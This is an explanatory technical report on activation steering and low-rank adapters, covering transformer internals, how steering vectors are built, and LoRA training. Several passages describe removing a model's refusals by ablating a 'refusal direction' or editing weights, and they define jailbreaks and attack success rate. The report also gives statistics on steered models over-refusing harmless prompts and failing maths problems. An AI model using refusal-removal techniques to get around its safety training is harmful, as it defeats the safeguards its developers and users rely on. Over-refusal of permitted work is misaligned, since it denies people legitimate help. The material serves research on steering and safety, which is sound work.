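# Activation steering and low-rank adapters: how they change a language model's behaviour without full retraining

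## Activations, weights and two ways to change a model's behaviour

Activation steering and low-rank adaptation change how a trained language model behaves without altering its original weights. Steering changes the numbers the model computes as it runs, usually by adding a fixed list of numbers (a steering vector) to its internal state. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, attaches small extra matrices to the model's layers and trains only those. People use both to change a model's tone, make it follow instructions better, or strengthen or remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

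The two techniques avoid full retraining in different ways. A steering vector may need no training at all, because it can be computed by subtracting one set of recorded activations from another. An adapter must be trained on data through many small corrections, but the original weights stay frozen and whoever runs the model can switch the adapter off. Most published experiments on either technique use open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, and there is little evidence on the largest commercial systems.

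### One token's path through a transformer

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer. As an example, this section follows the last token of the prompt "The food was" through a transformer.

The embedding matrix is a lookup table with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The row for "was" becomes that token's first activation. An activation, written h, is the list of numbers the model computes for one token at one layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the length of this list as hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

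The activation then passes through a stack of layers (GPT-3, from 2020, has 96), each with an attention part and an MLP part. Attention brings in information from other tokens, using several heads that run in parallel. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) sets out what each head computes. The head forms a query from the activation of "was" and a key from the activation of each token up to and including "was". The dot product of the query with each key, divided by a constant, gives that token's score. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. The head also applies another transformation to the same activations, and its output is the average of the results under those weights. If "food" gets a weight of 0.8, most of what this head contributes to "was" comes from "food".

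The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward block) multiplies the activation by a matrix to get a list that is typically four times as long. It then applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry and multiplies by another matrix to return to the original length. The MLP processes each position independently, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) notes, whereas attention heads use the current position and all earlier ones. An edit to one token's activation can therefore affect later tokens, but only through attention, and it cannot affect earlier tokens.

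Neither part overwrites the activation. Each adds its output to what is already there, so that in the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), put into words:

activation after a layer = activation before it + attention output + MLP output

This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output to it, and what one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. This is why steering can be so simple. A vector added at layer 20 is still in the sum at layer 30, along with everything the model's own layers have added. Later layers may partly cancel the vector, though, since Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some neurons and attention heads remove earlier contributions by adding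 their negative.

Modern transformers rescale the activation to a standard size before each attention and MLP part, so the effect of a steering vector depends on its length relative to the activation it is added to. If the vector is much longer than the activation, it will dominate the rescaled result.

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final activation into one score per vocabulary token, called a logit, and softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

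pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose only three tokens were possible after "The food was", with logits of 2 for "excellent", 1 for "cold" and 0 for "terrible". Their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. Raising the logit of "terrible" by 2 would make it as likely as "excellent", at about 42% each. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again for the next one. Because the final activation is a sum, Ferrando and colleagues can split the logits into a direct contribution from every component. A steering vector likewise affects the logits directly, and also indirectly by changing what later layers compute.

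### Weights or activations

Most of the arithmetic above is matrix multiplication. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write each such step as

h' = Wh + b

Here h is the input activation and h' is the output activation. The weights W are set during training and stay the same for every input, while h changes with each token. The bias b is a fixed list of numbers added at the end. Many recent models, including Llama, omit the bias, which is equivalent to setting b to zero.

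In this equation, "layer" means a single matrix multiplication, whereas a transformer layer contains several. Adapters attach to single matrices, while steering more often acts on the residual stream after a whole transformer layer. The equation covers that case too, because in the standard design the output of the MLP's last matrix is added directly to the residual stream, so adding a vector to that output is the same as adding it to the stream.

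There are two ways to get a different h' from the same h:

- change the weights: h' = (W + ΔW)h + b
- change the result: h' = Wh + b + mv

A LoRA adapter supplies ΔW, stored compactly as the product of two thin matrices, B and A. Steering supplies a vector, v, and a strength, m. Xu and colleagues treat both methods as adding a change to the activation. The adapter adds ΔWh, which depends on the input, and steering adds mv, which does not.

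Suppose activations have just two numbers, W leaves them unchanged, and b is zero. Let ΔW add the first number to the second, and let the steering term mv be (0, 3). For the input (3, 1), the changed weights and steering both give (3, 4), so the two edits would look identical to someone who tested only this input. For the input (0, 1), the changed weights give (0, 1), while steering gives (0, 4). Steering adds the same vector to every input, but that vector can change behaviour a great deal on one prompt and hardly at all on another, because the later layers are nonlinear.

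### Hooks, and adapters as extra branches

To steer a model, a programmer needs access to h' during the computation, which a hook provides. A hook is code attached to a layer, and it runs each time the layer produces an output. In PyTorch, a widely used neural-network library, the hook receives the layer's input and output, and if it returns a new value, that value replaces the output (PyTorch manual, *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*). Registering a hook also returns a handle for removing it.

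*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical experiment, which steered a model from one emotion towards another. The code attached hooks to three layers. At every step of generation, each hook added a multiple of a steering vector to the activation of every token, leaving the model's stored weights unchanged.

vLLM, an open-source program for serving models to many users at once, keeps the latest layer output and the rest of the residual stream as two separate arrays, so the hook in *VERS* (2026), a method for steering reasoning models, has to edit their sum. Hooks also have uses besides steering. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes passive programming, which records internal states without changing the output, from active programming, which alters those states. Passive programming is enough for monitoring suspicious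 prompts.

An adapter changes a layer's weights from W to W + BA, but software can compute its effect as an addition to the layer's output, because (W + BA)h equals Wh + BAh. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) defines the method this way: the frozen matrix and the adapter receive the same input, and the layer adds their outputs. PyTorch's code for a LoRA layer follows that definition closely. It computes the ordinary output and returns it immediately if the adapter is disabled. Otherwise, it runs the input through the two small matrices, scales the result and adds it to the ordinary output. An adapter that runs as a separate branch beside the original layer is called unmerged. A programmer could write the same adapter as a hook, since a hook receives both the layer's input and its output.

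This report treats the two techniques together because a steering hook and an unmerged adapter both leave W unchanged and add something to a layer's output at run time. An operator can turn either off between requests. The library described in Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* has one command to disable all of a model's adapters and another to re-enable them. However, some settings train the model's own biases along with the adapter, and disabling the adapter then does not restore the original outputs, according to Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation*.

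An operator can also merge an adapter by computing W + BA once and storing the result in place of W. This removes the extra branch and the computing time it added. Hu and colleagues point out that subtracting BA recovers the old weights, but this requires having BA. Someone who downloads only the merged model sees one set of weights, with no visible division between the original values and the adapter's changes.

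### Fine-tuning, refusals and attack success rate

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, adjusting them step by step to raise the probability of each token in the desired answers. It produces a complete new copy of the model for each task. Hu and colleagues estimate that a hundred fully fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 would take up about 35 terabytes, while one copy with a hundred small adapters would take up about 354 gigabytes.

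Training can also use people's preferences between answers instead of example answers to imitate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, as *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, developers first train a separate reward model on these preferences, then train the language model to score well with it. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains the language model on the preferences directly.

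Safety training applies these methods to dangerous requests. Developers collect questions about topics such as making a weapon, and train the model to decline them, either by giving it refusals to imitate or by rewarding it for refusing. Refusals come from the same weights and activations as everything else the model does, not from a dedicated rule, so changing either can weaken them, sometimes unintentionally. Many services also run separate filters outside the model.

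A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to answer a request that its safety training taught it to refuse. The familiar ones are prompts, such as a role-play scenario, an encoded request, or a string of odd characters found by a search program. Someone who controls the model's activations or weights can remove the refusals by editing those directly, without needing a special prompt.

The usual measure of success is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer. If a model gives harmful answers to 12 of 100 such requests, its ASR is 12%. The number depends on which requests the testers chose and how they decided what counts as harmful. A simple method searches each answer for phrases such as "I can't help" and counts everything else as a success. A model that steering has made incoherent then gets a high ASR, even though its answers are useless.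 Having a person or another model read the answers avoids this error but takes more work. Utility is therefore worth tracking alongside ASR. It measures how coherent, relevant and correct outputs remain, apart from the behaviour that the edit targets.

An ASR also means little without a comparison, and the natural comparison is the base model's ASR on the same requests, scored by the same judge. "Base model" here means the model before the edit, even if it has already had chat and safety training. Many papers use the term only for a model that has had neither.

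### Concepts as directions

The usual explanation for why adding one fixed vector to an activation has a sensible effect is the linear representation hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a concept such as positive sentiment, French or truthfulness corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. How far an activation extends along that direction then measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the vector increases it. The individual numbers in an activation need not mean anything. As Elhage and colleagues observe, one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour.

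Ostermann and colleagues trace the idea back to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that earlier language software used to represent words. They credit Park and colleagues (2024) with a formal version, which links reading a concept from an activation, using a linear formula, to changing the output by adding a vector. In principle, one could be possible without the other. Park and colleagues found such directions for a wide range of concepts in LLaMA-2.

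There are good reasons not to take the hypothesis too literally. First, a model may represent more concepts than its residual stream has dimensions. Their directions then cannot all be at right angles, so pushing activations along one also moves them along others. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, by Elhage and colleagues' count, a hundred times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions. Sutter and colleagues (2025), whom Ostermann and colleagues cite against their own position, raise a more fundamental problem. Researchers often support the claim that part of a network implements a given algorithm by mapping its activations onto the algorithm's variables. Sutter and colleagues showed that many such claims become vacuous if the mapping doesn't have to be linear. The claims are therefore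 informative only if linearity is assumed, and that assumption may fail for some concepts, layers or models.

Steering can work even if activations are only approximately linear. Ostermann and colleagues assume only that activations are close enough to linear, in enough places, for an added vector to have a predictable effect. Xu and colleagues offer some direct evidence from two models, Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. They varied the steering strength and compared the probability of an answer expressing the target concept with that of a matching answer expressing its opposite. The logarithm of the ratio rose roughly in a straight line at small strengths, then curved and flattened out. The straight part proves little by itself, since almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough range. Steering is useful because the straight part can be long enough to change what the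 model writes, but this has to be checked for each concept and model.

### History

The two techniques have separate origins. In 2017 Radford and colleagues found a "sentiment neuron" in a language model, a single unit whose value they could fix to make the generated text positive or negative. Adapters date from 2019, when Houlsby and colleagues inserted small trainable modules between the layers of a frozen model. Those modules ran in sequence with the original layers and slowed the model. Hu and colleagues later measured a delay of 20 to 30% on GPT-2 medium when it processed one short text at a time. In 2021, LoRA put the trained matrices beside the existing ones, so an operator could merge them and avoid the delay. Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition in 2023. They recorded a model's activations on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and used the difference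 as a steering vector.

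## How a steering vector is made and applied while the model runs

Activation addition needs only one pair of prompts. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) steered a model with the "Love" minus "Hate" vector, and it continued the prompt "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. But a vector made from one pair also contains unintended differences between the prompts, such as how "Love" and "Hate" are spelled and which words tend to appear next to them.

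Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, reduced this noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs. Many later methods use contrastive activation addition (CAA) with one or two steps changed.

### The basic procedure

1. Write pairs of inputs that differ in the target behaviour and in as little else as possible. CAA uses questions with two possible answers, each written out twice: once ending with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, and once with the other letter.
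2. Run the model on every input and record the activation at one layer and one token position. CAA records it at the answer letter.
3. Subtract the activations within each pair and average the differences over all n pairs. This gives the steering vector: v = (1/n) Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻).
4. Choose a strength, m.
5. Attach a hook to the same layer. Whenever the model runs, the hook adds mv to the activations of the chosen tokens: h' = h + mv.

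*Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) explains that activations are recorded at the last token of a text because attention lets that token draw on everything before it. In CAA, the model processes the question and both options before it reaches the answer letter.

The average of the paired differences equals the difference between the two groups' averages, so the inputs do not need to come in pairs. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, made a refusal vector by subtracting the mean activation on 128 harmless instructions from the mean on 128 harmful ones. The second group does not need to be the opposite of the first. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) describes subtracting the mean activation on a sample of general training text, which suits targets with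 no obvious opposite.

### A worked example

Suppose the target behaviour is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whatever they say. In this example, each activation has three numbers and we use two questions. The sycophantic answer is A for question 1 and B for question 2.

| | Sycophantic answer | Other answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | (5, 2, 6), letter A | (1, 0, 3), letter B | (4, 2, 3) |
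| Question 2 | (3, 0, 7), letter B | (1, 2, 2), letter A | (2, −2, 5) |
| Mean | (4, 1, 6.5) | (1, 1, 2.5) | (3, 0, 4) |

The steering vector v is (3, 0, 4). The second number in each activation is 2 for the letter A and 0 for B, regardless of sycophancy. It cancels because each letter is the sycophantic answer once. If the sycophantic answer had been A every time, v would partly have been a vector for the letter A. Real activations also contain information about the letter. Panickssery and colleagues could always separate their recordings by letter, even when the recordings didn't separate by behaviour.

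Suppose the model processes a new prompt, and one token's activation at this layer is (2, 1, 1). With m = 1, the hook changes it to (5, 1, 5), and with m = 2, to (8, 1, 9). With m = −1, the hook changes it to (−1, 1, −3), which pushes the model away from sycophancy.

The steering vector v has length 5, since 3² + 0² + 4² = 25, and dividing it by 5 gives a vector of length 1 in the same direction, u = (0.6, 0, 0.8). The dot product h·u, called the projection, measures how far an activation h extends in this direction. For h = (2, 1, 1), the projection is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and steering with strength m = 1 raises it to 7. The sycophantic examples have an average projection of 7.6 and the others 2.6, so a strength of 1 moves an activation by the difference between the two averages.

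Zhengxuan Wu (2025) estimates in *On representation steering* that adding a steering vector increases the arithmetic in a typical 7-billion-parameter model by about 0.0002%.

### Other ways to find a direction

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, pool the positive and negative activations, subtract the overall mean μ from each, and take the unit vector u that maximises

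Σᵢ ((hᵢ − μ)·u)²

If the examples differ mainly in the behaviour, u will be close to the direction of the mean difference. If they differ more in topic or length, u may capture that difference instead. *VISPA* (2026) reduces this risk by applying PCA to the differences within pairs, which removes whatever the two members of a pair share. PCA also doesn't determine the sign of u, because u and −u fit the data equally well, so someone has to check which of them strengthens the behaviour.

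Another option is to train the vector by gradient descent. The programmer freezes the model's weights, adds a trial vector v at one layer, and measures how improbable the model finds a set of desired answers y to prompts x:

L(v) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, v)

Each training step moves v slightly in the direction that lowers L. This is ordinary training, except that it adjusts only the few thousand numbers in v. Cheng and colleagues trained refusal vectors this way. They also trained them with a preference objective, which uses pairs of answers that differ only in whether they express the concept.

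The trained vectors pointed in quite different directions from each other and from the mean difference, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Yet when Cheng and colleagues traced which connections between model components carried each vector's effect, the sets overlapped by roughly 90% or more, and the connections found for one vector also carried most of the effect of the others. A behaviour therefore need not have a single correct steering vector, at least for refusal in the two small models they compared, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B.

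Training a classifier on recorded activations is simpler because it doesn't require running the model again at every step. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, fitted a logistic regression that separates honest from dishonest answers and used its weights as the direction. This direction was close to the mean difference at every layer.

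A sparse autoencoder supplies directions without any contrasting examples. It is a separate network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here b is a fixed offset, each d is a learned direction (a "feature"), and most of the coefficients a are zero for any given token. Researchers read the texts on which a coefficient is large to work out what its feature represents. They can then steer by adding m times that feature's direction, or by setting its coefficient to a chosen value. Finding the right feature is difficult, and a feature that is active on text about a concept may not be good at making the model produce that concept. Ostermann and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation by Wu and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders steered less well than mean differences and trained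 vectors. They also cite later work by Arad and colleagues that improved the results by selecting features better.

All these methods estimate a direction after the model has been trained. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model whose parameters include a direction for each concept. The model uses these directions to make predictions, and a programmer can add one without estimating it first.

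### Removing a component or setting its size

Adding mv raises the projection by the same amount regardless of its starting value. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies this as a major limitation, because an activation that already shows the behaviour strongly is shifted as much as one that doesn't show it at all.

Directional ablation takes the existing amount into account by subtracting all of it. In the notation of the worked example, the formula that *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) gives is

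h' = h − (h·u)u

The projection of (2, 1, 1) is 2, so ablation subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) and leaves (0.8, 1, −0.6), whose projection is 0. The projection determines how much to subtract, so researchers don't have to choose a strength. They often use ablation to remove the refusal direction. But a projection of 0 does not necessarily mean that the behaviour is absent. In the example, the non-sycophantic answers had an average projection of 2.6, so ablation leaves the activation's projection below their average.

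A more general formula sets the projection to any chosen value, z:

h' = h + (z − h·u)u

Setting z to 0 gives ablation. Setting z to 7 turns (2, 1, 1) into (5, 1, 5), the same result as adding v. But if an activation's projection is already 7, setting z to 7 leaves it unchanged, while adding v raises its projection to 12.

Herbster and colleagues apply this formula only to tokens whose projection falls below a threshold, t, which they take from their classifier. Their target is the average projection of the positive examples plus a chosen number of standard deviations. In a second method, they reflect low projections across the threshold:

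h' = h + 2m(t − h·u)u, if h·u < t

With t = 5 and m = 1, a token's projection of 2 moves to 8, while a projection of 4.9 moves only to 5.1. In tests on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B, where system prompts told the model to be dishonest or dismissive, both methods restored the desired behaviour about as well as adding a fixed vector and did less damage to general abilities.

A linear classifier, or probe, can also set the strength directly. A probe computes a score, g(h) = w·h + β, and converts it into a probability that the concept is present. Adding m times the unit vector along w raises the score by m|w|, where |w| is the length of w. The smallest strength that reaches a target score g₀ is therefore

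m = max(0, (g₀ − g(h)) / |w|)

If the score is −1, |w| is 0.5, and the target is a 90% probability (a score of about 2.2), then m is about 6.4. If the activation already meets the target, m is zero. *RAPTOR* (2026) uses this rule, which comes from an earlier method called GCAV.

A score can be misleading for prompts unlike any used to make the vector. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) therefore adds a second factor that leaves the steering strength unchanged for familiar prompts, reduces it for unusual ones, and sets it to zero when a prompt looks more unusual than every prompt in a reference set.

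*Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes two methods that change the activation without adding a vector of fixed size. Angular steering rotates the activation within a plane, which preserves its length. SADI selects the entries that differ most between the contrasting examples and amplifies them in proportion to their current values.

### Choosing the layer, tokens and strength

Theory gives little help with the choice of layer, so researchers usually try many and keep the one with the largest effect. Panickssery and colleagues found that layer 13 of 32 worked best in Llama 2 7B, and usually layer 14 or 15 of 40 in the 13B model. The positive and negative activations had begun to form separate clusters about a third of the way through the model. For refusal in the 7B model, no separation was visible at layer 9, but it was clear at layer 10. A vector taken from a layer before the clusters separate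 is unlikely to capture the behaviour, and a vector added very near the end of the model has few layers left to act on it.

The best layer to steer varies considerably. Turner and colleagues made GPT-2-XL write about weddings most reliably by steering at layer 6 of 48. Herbster and colleagues got their best results near layer 26 of 80 for honesty and at layer 29 for compassion, and Cheng and colleagues used layer 15 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B. The middle layers, which are commonly recommended, are a reasonable place to start a search.

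Methods also differ in which tokens they steer. CAA adds the vector at every position after the user's prompt, while Cheng and colleagues steer the prompt as well. *Steering Awareness* (2025) describes adding it only at the last prompt token, at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Steering the whole prompt changes the stored information that every answer token draws on, so it can have a larger effect than steering the answer alone at the same strength.

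The effect of a given m depends on the vector's length, the model and the concept. *Steering Awareness* keeps its vectors at their original lengths, so the same m changes the activations more when the vector is longer. Herbster and colleagues rescale their vectors so that m = 1 equals the gap between the two groups, as in the worked example. To add the same behaviour, Lee and colleagues needed a strength of 1.1 for the model Zephyr Beta and 26 for Danube 3. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports that even within one model, the same strength changes the output logits more for some concepts than for others. It therefore sets the strength for each concept so that the largest effect on any token's logit equals a fixed target.

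In practice, people choose m by testing several values on held-out prompts. Panickssery and colleagues limited the range of m because larger multipliers made the text worse. Herbster and colleagues chose the setting that most increased the desired trait while keeping coherence to at least 90% of its unsteered level, and *PatchBench* (2026) uses a similar rule for refusal.

### How a push reaches later tokens

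If a hook changes one token's activation at layer 15, layer 16 computes that token's query, key and value from the changed activation. Each attention head averages values across tokens, so any later token that attends to this one receives part of the change.

If we ignore the rescaling before attention, the token's value is W_V h for some matrix W_V, and steering changes it to W_V h + mW_V v. If a later token gives the steered token an attention weight of 0.8, the head's output for the later token shifts by 0.8mW_V v. If the hook steers every token, the shift is the full mW_V v however the head distributes its attention, because the attention weights sum to 1.

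Steering could also change the attention weights through the queries and keys. *DISCO* (2025) proves that adding the same vector to every key leaves the weights unchanged, because it shifts all of a query's scores by the same amount and softmax depends only on the differences between scores. But adding a vector to the queries does redistribute attention.

Cheng and colleagues tested how much steering for refusal depends on changes in attention. They steered three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters while holding every attention score at its unsteered value, and performance fell by only 8.83%. Steering therefore worked mainly by changing the content that tokens passed on, and depended little on changes in which tokens attended to which. About a tenth of the connections from the steering layer upwards were enough to recover 85% of the effect.

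*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports something similar for a trained reasoning vector near the end of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The vector left the attention pattern unchanged, and a vector trained for a position just after the attention step did equally well. This may not hold for every behaviour. For instance, a vector that makes a model look up different facts in a long document might depend much more on redirecting attention.

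A KV cache stores the keys and values of tokens the model has already processed, so the model does not have to recompute them for each new token. Steering fills this cache with altered keys and values. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) argues that the effect can build up, because the hook steers each new token, which also attends to tokens steered earlier. It proposes instead editing the cached keys and values once, at one position, after the model has processed the prompt. The altered cache then influences everything the model writes.

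*Knowledge Packs* (2026) also describes steering through the cache, but by changing only the values. Editing the keys too cut coherence to 27% at a strength of 1, probably because the model rotates keys, but not values, to mark each token's position. Editing only the middle third of the layers worked as well as editing all of them.

### Steering only when a condition holds

A refusal vector tends to make a model refuse harmless requests along with harmful ones. Lee and colleagues' conditional activation steering (CAST) tests the prompt first and adds the vector only if the prompt meets a condition. It needs a steering vector v for the behaviour and a second vector, c, for the condition, such as a request being harmful:

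h' = h + f·mv, where f = 1 if sim(h, proj_c h) > θ, and f = 0 otherwise

Here proj_c h is the part of h that lies along c, "sim" is cosine similarity and θ is a threshold. The similarity equals |h·c| / (|h||c|), the share of the activation's length that lies along c. The software also applies a smoothing function to the projection. The similarity ignores sign, so an activation that points away from c scores as high as one that points equally strongly towards it. On some layers, harmful prompts score lower than harmless ones, so CAST steers there when the similarity is below θ.

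To make the refusal vector, Lee and colleagues combined 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical openings of refusals or compliant answers, which gave 10,000 contrasting pairs. They averaged the activations over the openings and applied PCA. For the condition vector, they generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories, matched each with a random harmless instruction, and averaged over all the tokens in each prompt. They then searched the first half of the model's layers for the layer, threshold and direction of comparison that best separated the two groups. In Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model, the hook checks layer 7 and, if the similarity is below 0.048, adds the refusal vector at layer 15 and layers 17 to 24 with a strength of 1.7.

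The check happens only once, while the model processes the prompt. If the prompt meets the condition, the hook steers every token of the answer. Otherwise it steers none of them, even if the answer turns harmful halfway through.

Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each model refused.

| Model | Harmful: base | Harmful: plain steering | Harmful: CAST | Harmless: base | Harmless: plain steering | Harmless: CAST |
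|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 46 | 100 | 91 | 0 | 96 | 2 |
| Danube 3 4B | 46 | 77 | 70 | 1 | 46 | 2 |
| OLMo SFT 7B | 53 | 93 | 86 | 5 | 90 | 6 |
| Zephyr Beta 7B | 36 | 99 | 88 | 0 | 95 | 7 |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19 | 98 | 83 | 1 | 92 | 2 |
| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 26 | 99 | 83 | 2 | 99 | 3 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 81 | 84 | 87 | 3 | 81 | 3 |

Six of the seven models refused more than 80% of harmless prompts with plain steering, but none refused more than 7% with CAST. However, CAST lowered the refusal rate for harmful prompts by 7 to 16 percentage points in every model except the largest.

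CAST is probably less dependable than these results suggest. The harmless test prompts came from the same dataset as the harmless examples used to make the condition vector, and the harmful training prompts were variations on prompts from the same collection as the harmful test prompts. The scoring also counted any answer containing words such as "harm", "illegal" or "sorry" as a refusal, so it could count a harmful answer as a refusal.

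Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, later applied CAST to three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and tested them on two sets of maths problems, MATH and GSM8K. All three scored 0% on both. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B had scored 45% on MATH and 81% on GSM8K. Sheng and colleagues attribute the failure to CAST's condition, which misclassified maths problems as malicious and triggered refusals. They were comparing CAST with their own method, and a different threshold might have avoided a total failure. Still, the result shows that a condition can badly misclassify an unfamiliar kind of text.

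*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reports the opposite error in its experiments on reducing toxic language, where CAST's condition often failed to trigger in Gemma 2 2B. Increasing the vector's strength does not help when the hook never applies it.

Sheng and colleagues' own method has no threshold. It replaces the fixed vector with a matrix D that multiplies the activation:

h' = h + mDh

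They restrict D to directions that activations on benign prompts hardly use, so Dh is close to zero for those prompts. Within that restriction, they fit D so that Dh is close to the refusal vector for malicious prompts. With this steering, Llama-3.1-8B scored 46% on MATH and 84% on GSM8K, about the same as without it. But D depends on the examples used to fit it, so a benign prompt very different from those examples could still be steered towards refusal.

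Operators can combine explicit conditions into rules. For example, Lee and colleagues made models refuse prompts about either hate speech or legal opinions. They also reversed the comparison, so that a model refused prompts on every topic except one. This worked better when the permitted topic was very different from the others.

### What removing the hook restores

Ostermann and colleagues list reversibility among the advantages of steering. Once a programmer removes the hook, the model processes new prompts exactly as it did before.

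When steering is switched off partway through a conversation, the text that the model wrote under steering remains part of its input and can affect what it writes next. If steering made the first half of an answer flattering, the unsteered model may well continue in the same tone.

The KV cache also still contains the keys and values that the model computed under steering, so later tokens attend to them even after the hook is removed. Cache steering relies on this effect to change the text that follows with a single edit to the cache. Removing a hook halfway through an answer therefore probably leaves the model partly steered, but how strongly and for how long would have to be measured for each behaviour.

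An operator can clear the cache and run the unsteered model over the whole conversation again. This replaces the altered keys and values but keeps the text the model wrote while steered. To undo both, the operator has to discard everything the model wrote after steering began and generate it again without steering.

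## How a low-rank adapter changes what a layer computes

A low-rank adapter uses the activation to calculate what it adds, so it can add a lot at one token and nothing at the next. A steering vector needs extra code to vary from token to token.

### Two thin matrices

Suppose a layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W with d_out rows and d_in columns. The change that full fine-tuning learns, ΔW, has as many entries as W. Hu and colleagues suspected that a much simpler change would do. Aghajanyan and colleagues had found in 2020 that language models still learn well when training can only move their weights within a small random subspace. LoRA therefore restricts the change to a product of two thin matrices:

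ΔW = (α/r)BA

A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns. The rank r is usually far smaller than d_in or d_out, and α is a constant that the programmer sets before training. Leaving out the bias, the layer now computes (W + ΔW)h, which is

h' = Wh + (α/r)BAh

For example, take an input of three numbers, h = (2, 1, 1), and an adapter with r = 2 and α = 4.

1. The rows of A are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, −1). Their dot products with h are 2 and 0, so Ah = (2, 0).
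2. The columns of B are (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0). BAh is 2 times the first column plus 0 times the second, which is (0, 0, 2).
3. The scaling factor α/r is 2, so the adapter adds (0, 0, 4) to Wh.

For the input (2, 3, 1), Ah is (2, 2) and the adapter adds (4, 0, 4). The rows of A are the r directions that the adapter reads from the input, and the columns of B are the r directions it writes to the output. Any part of h at right angles to every row of A does not affect what the adapter adds, which is always a mixture of the columns of B.

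### Training A and B

The training loop is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning, except that it updates only A and B:

1. Choose which of the model's matrices to adapt. For each one, fill A with small random numbers and B with zeros.
2. Run the model on a batch of examples and compute the loss, which usually measures how improbable the model finds the desired answers.
3. Work backwards through the layers to find how a small change in each entry of A and B would change the loss.
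4. Move each entry slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, leave W alone, and return to step 2.

Because B starts at zero, BA is zero too, and the edited model begins with exactly the base model's behaviour. A cannot also start at zero. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to h', then

gradient for B = (α/r) g(Ah)ᵀ

gradient for A = (α/r) (Bᵀg)hᵀ

While B is zero, the gradient for A is zero, so the first step changes only B. If A were zero as well, both gradients would be zero and training would never start. *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments that the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025, explains that changes to A have little effect while B is small, so learning effectively speeds up as B grows.

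Dividing by r makes it easier to try different ranks. BA is the sum of r pieces, one for each row of A and its matching column of B, so (1/r)BA is their average. At the first training step, every piece has the same expected change, so averaging more of them doesn't alter the expected result. In Thinking Machines' experiments, the early learning curves for different ranks were so close that the researchers worried about a bug. They set α to 32 throughout, which gives a scaling factor of 4 at rank 8 and 0.5 at rank 64. The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and the best rate for adapters was consistently about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. The researchers have no adequate explanation for this ratio.

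Freezing W saves a lot of memory, because the usual optimiser, Adam, stores extra running averages for every weight it trains. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. The saving in arithmetic is smaller. For an N by N matrix, full fine-tuning takes about 3N² multiplications per token: N² to compute the output, N² to pass the gradient back to earlier layers, and N² to compute the gradient for W. LoRA still needs the first two but, by Thinking Machines' count, replaces the third with about 6Nr multiplications for A and B. With N = 4096 and r = 8, LoRA takes 67% as many multiplications as full fine-tuning.

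### How big an adapter is

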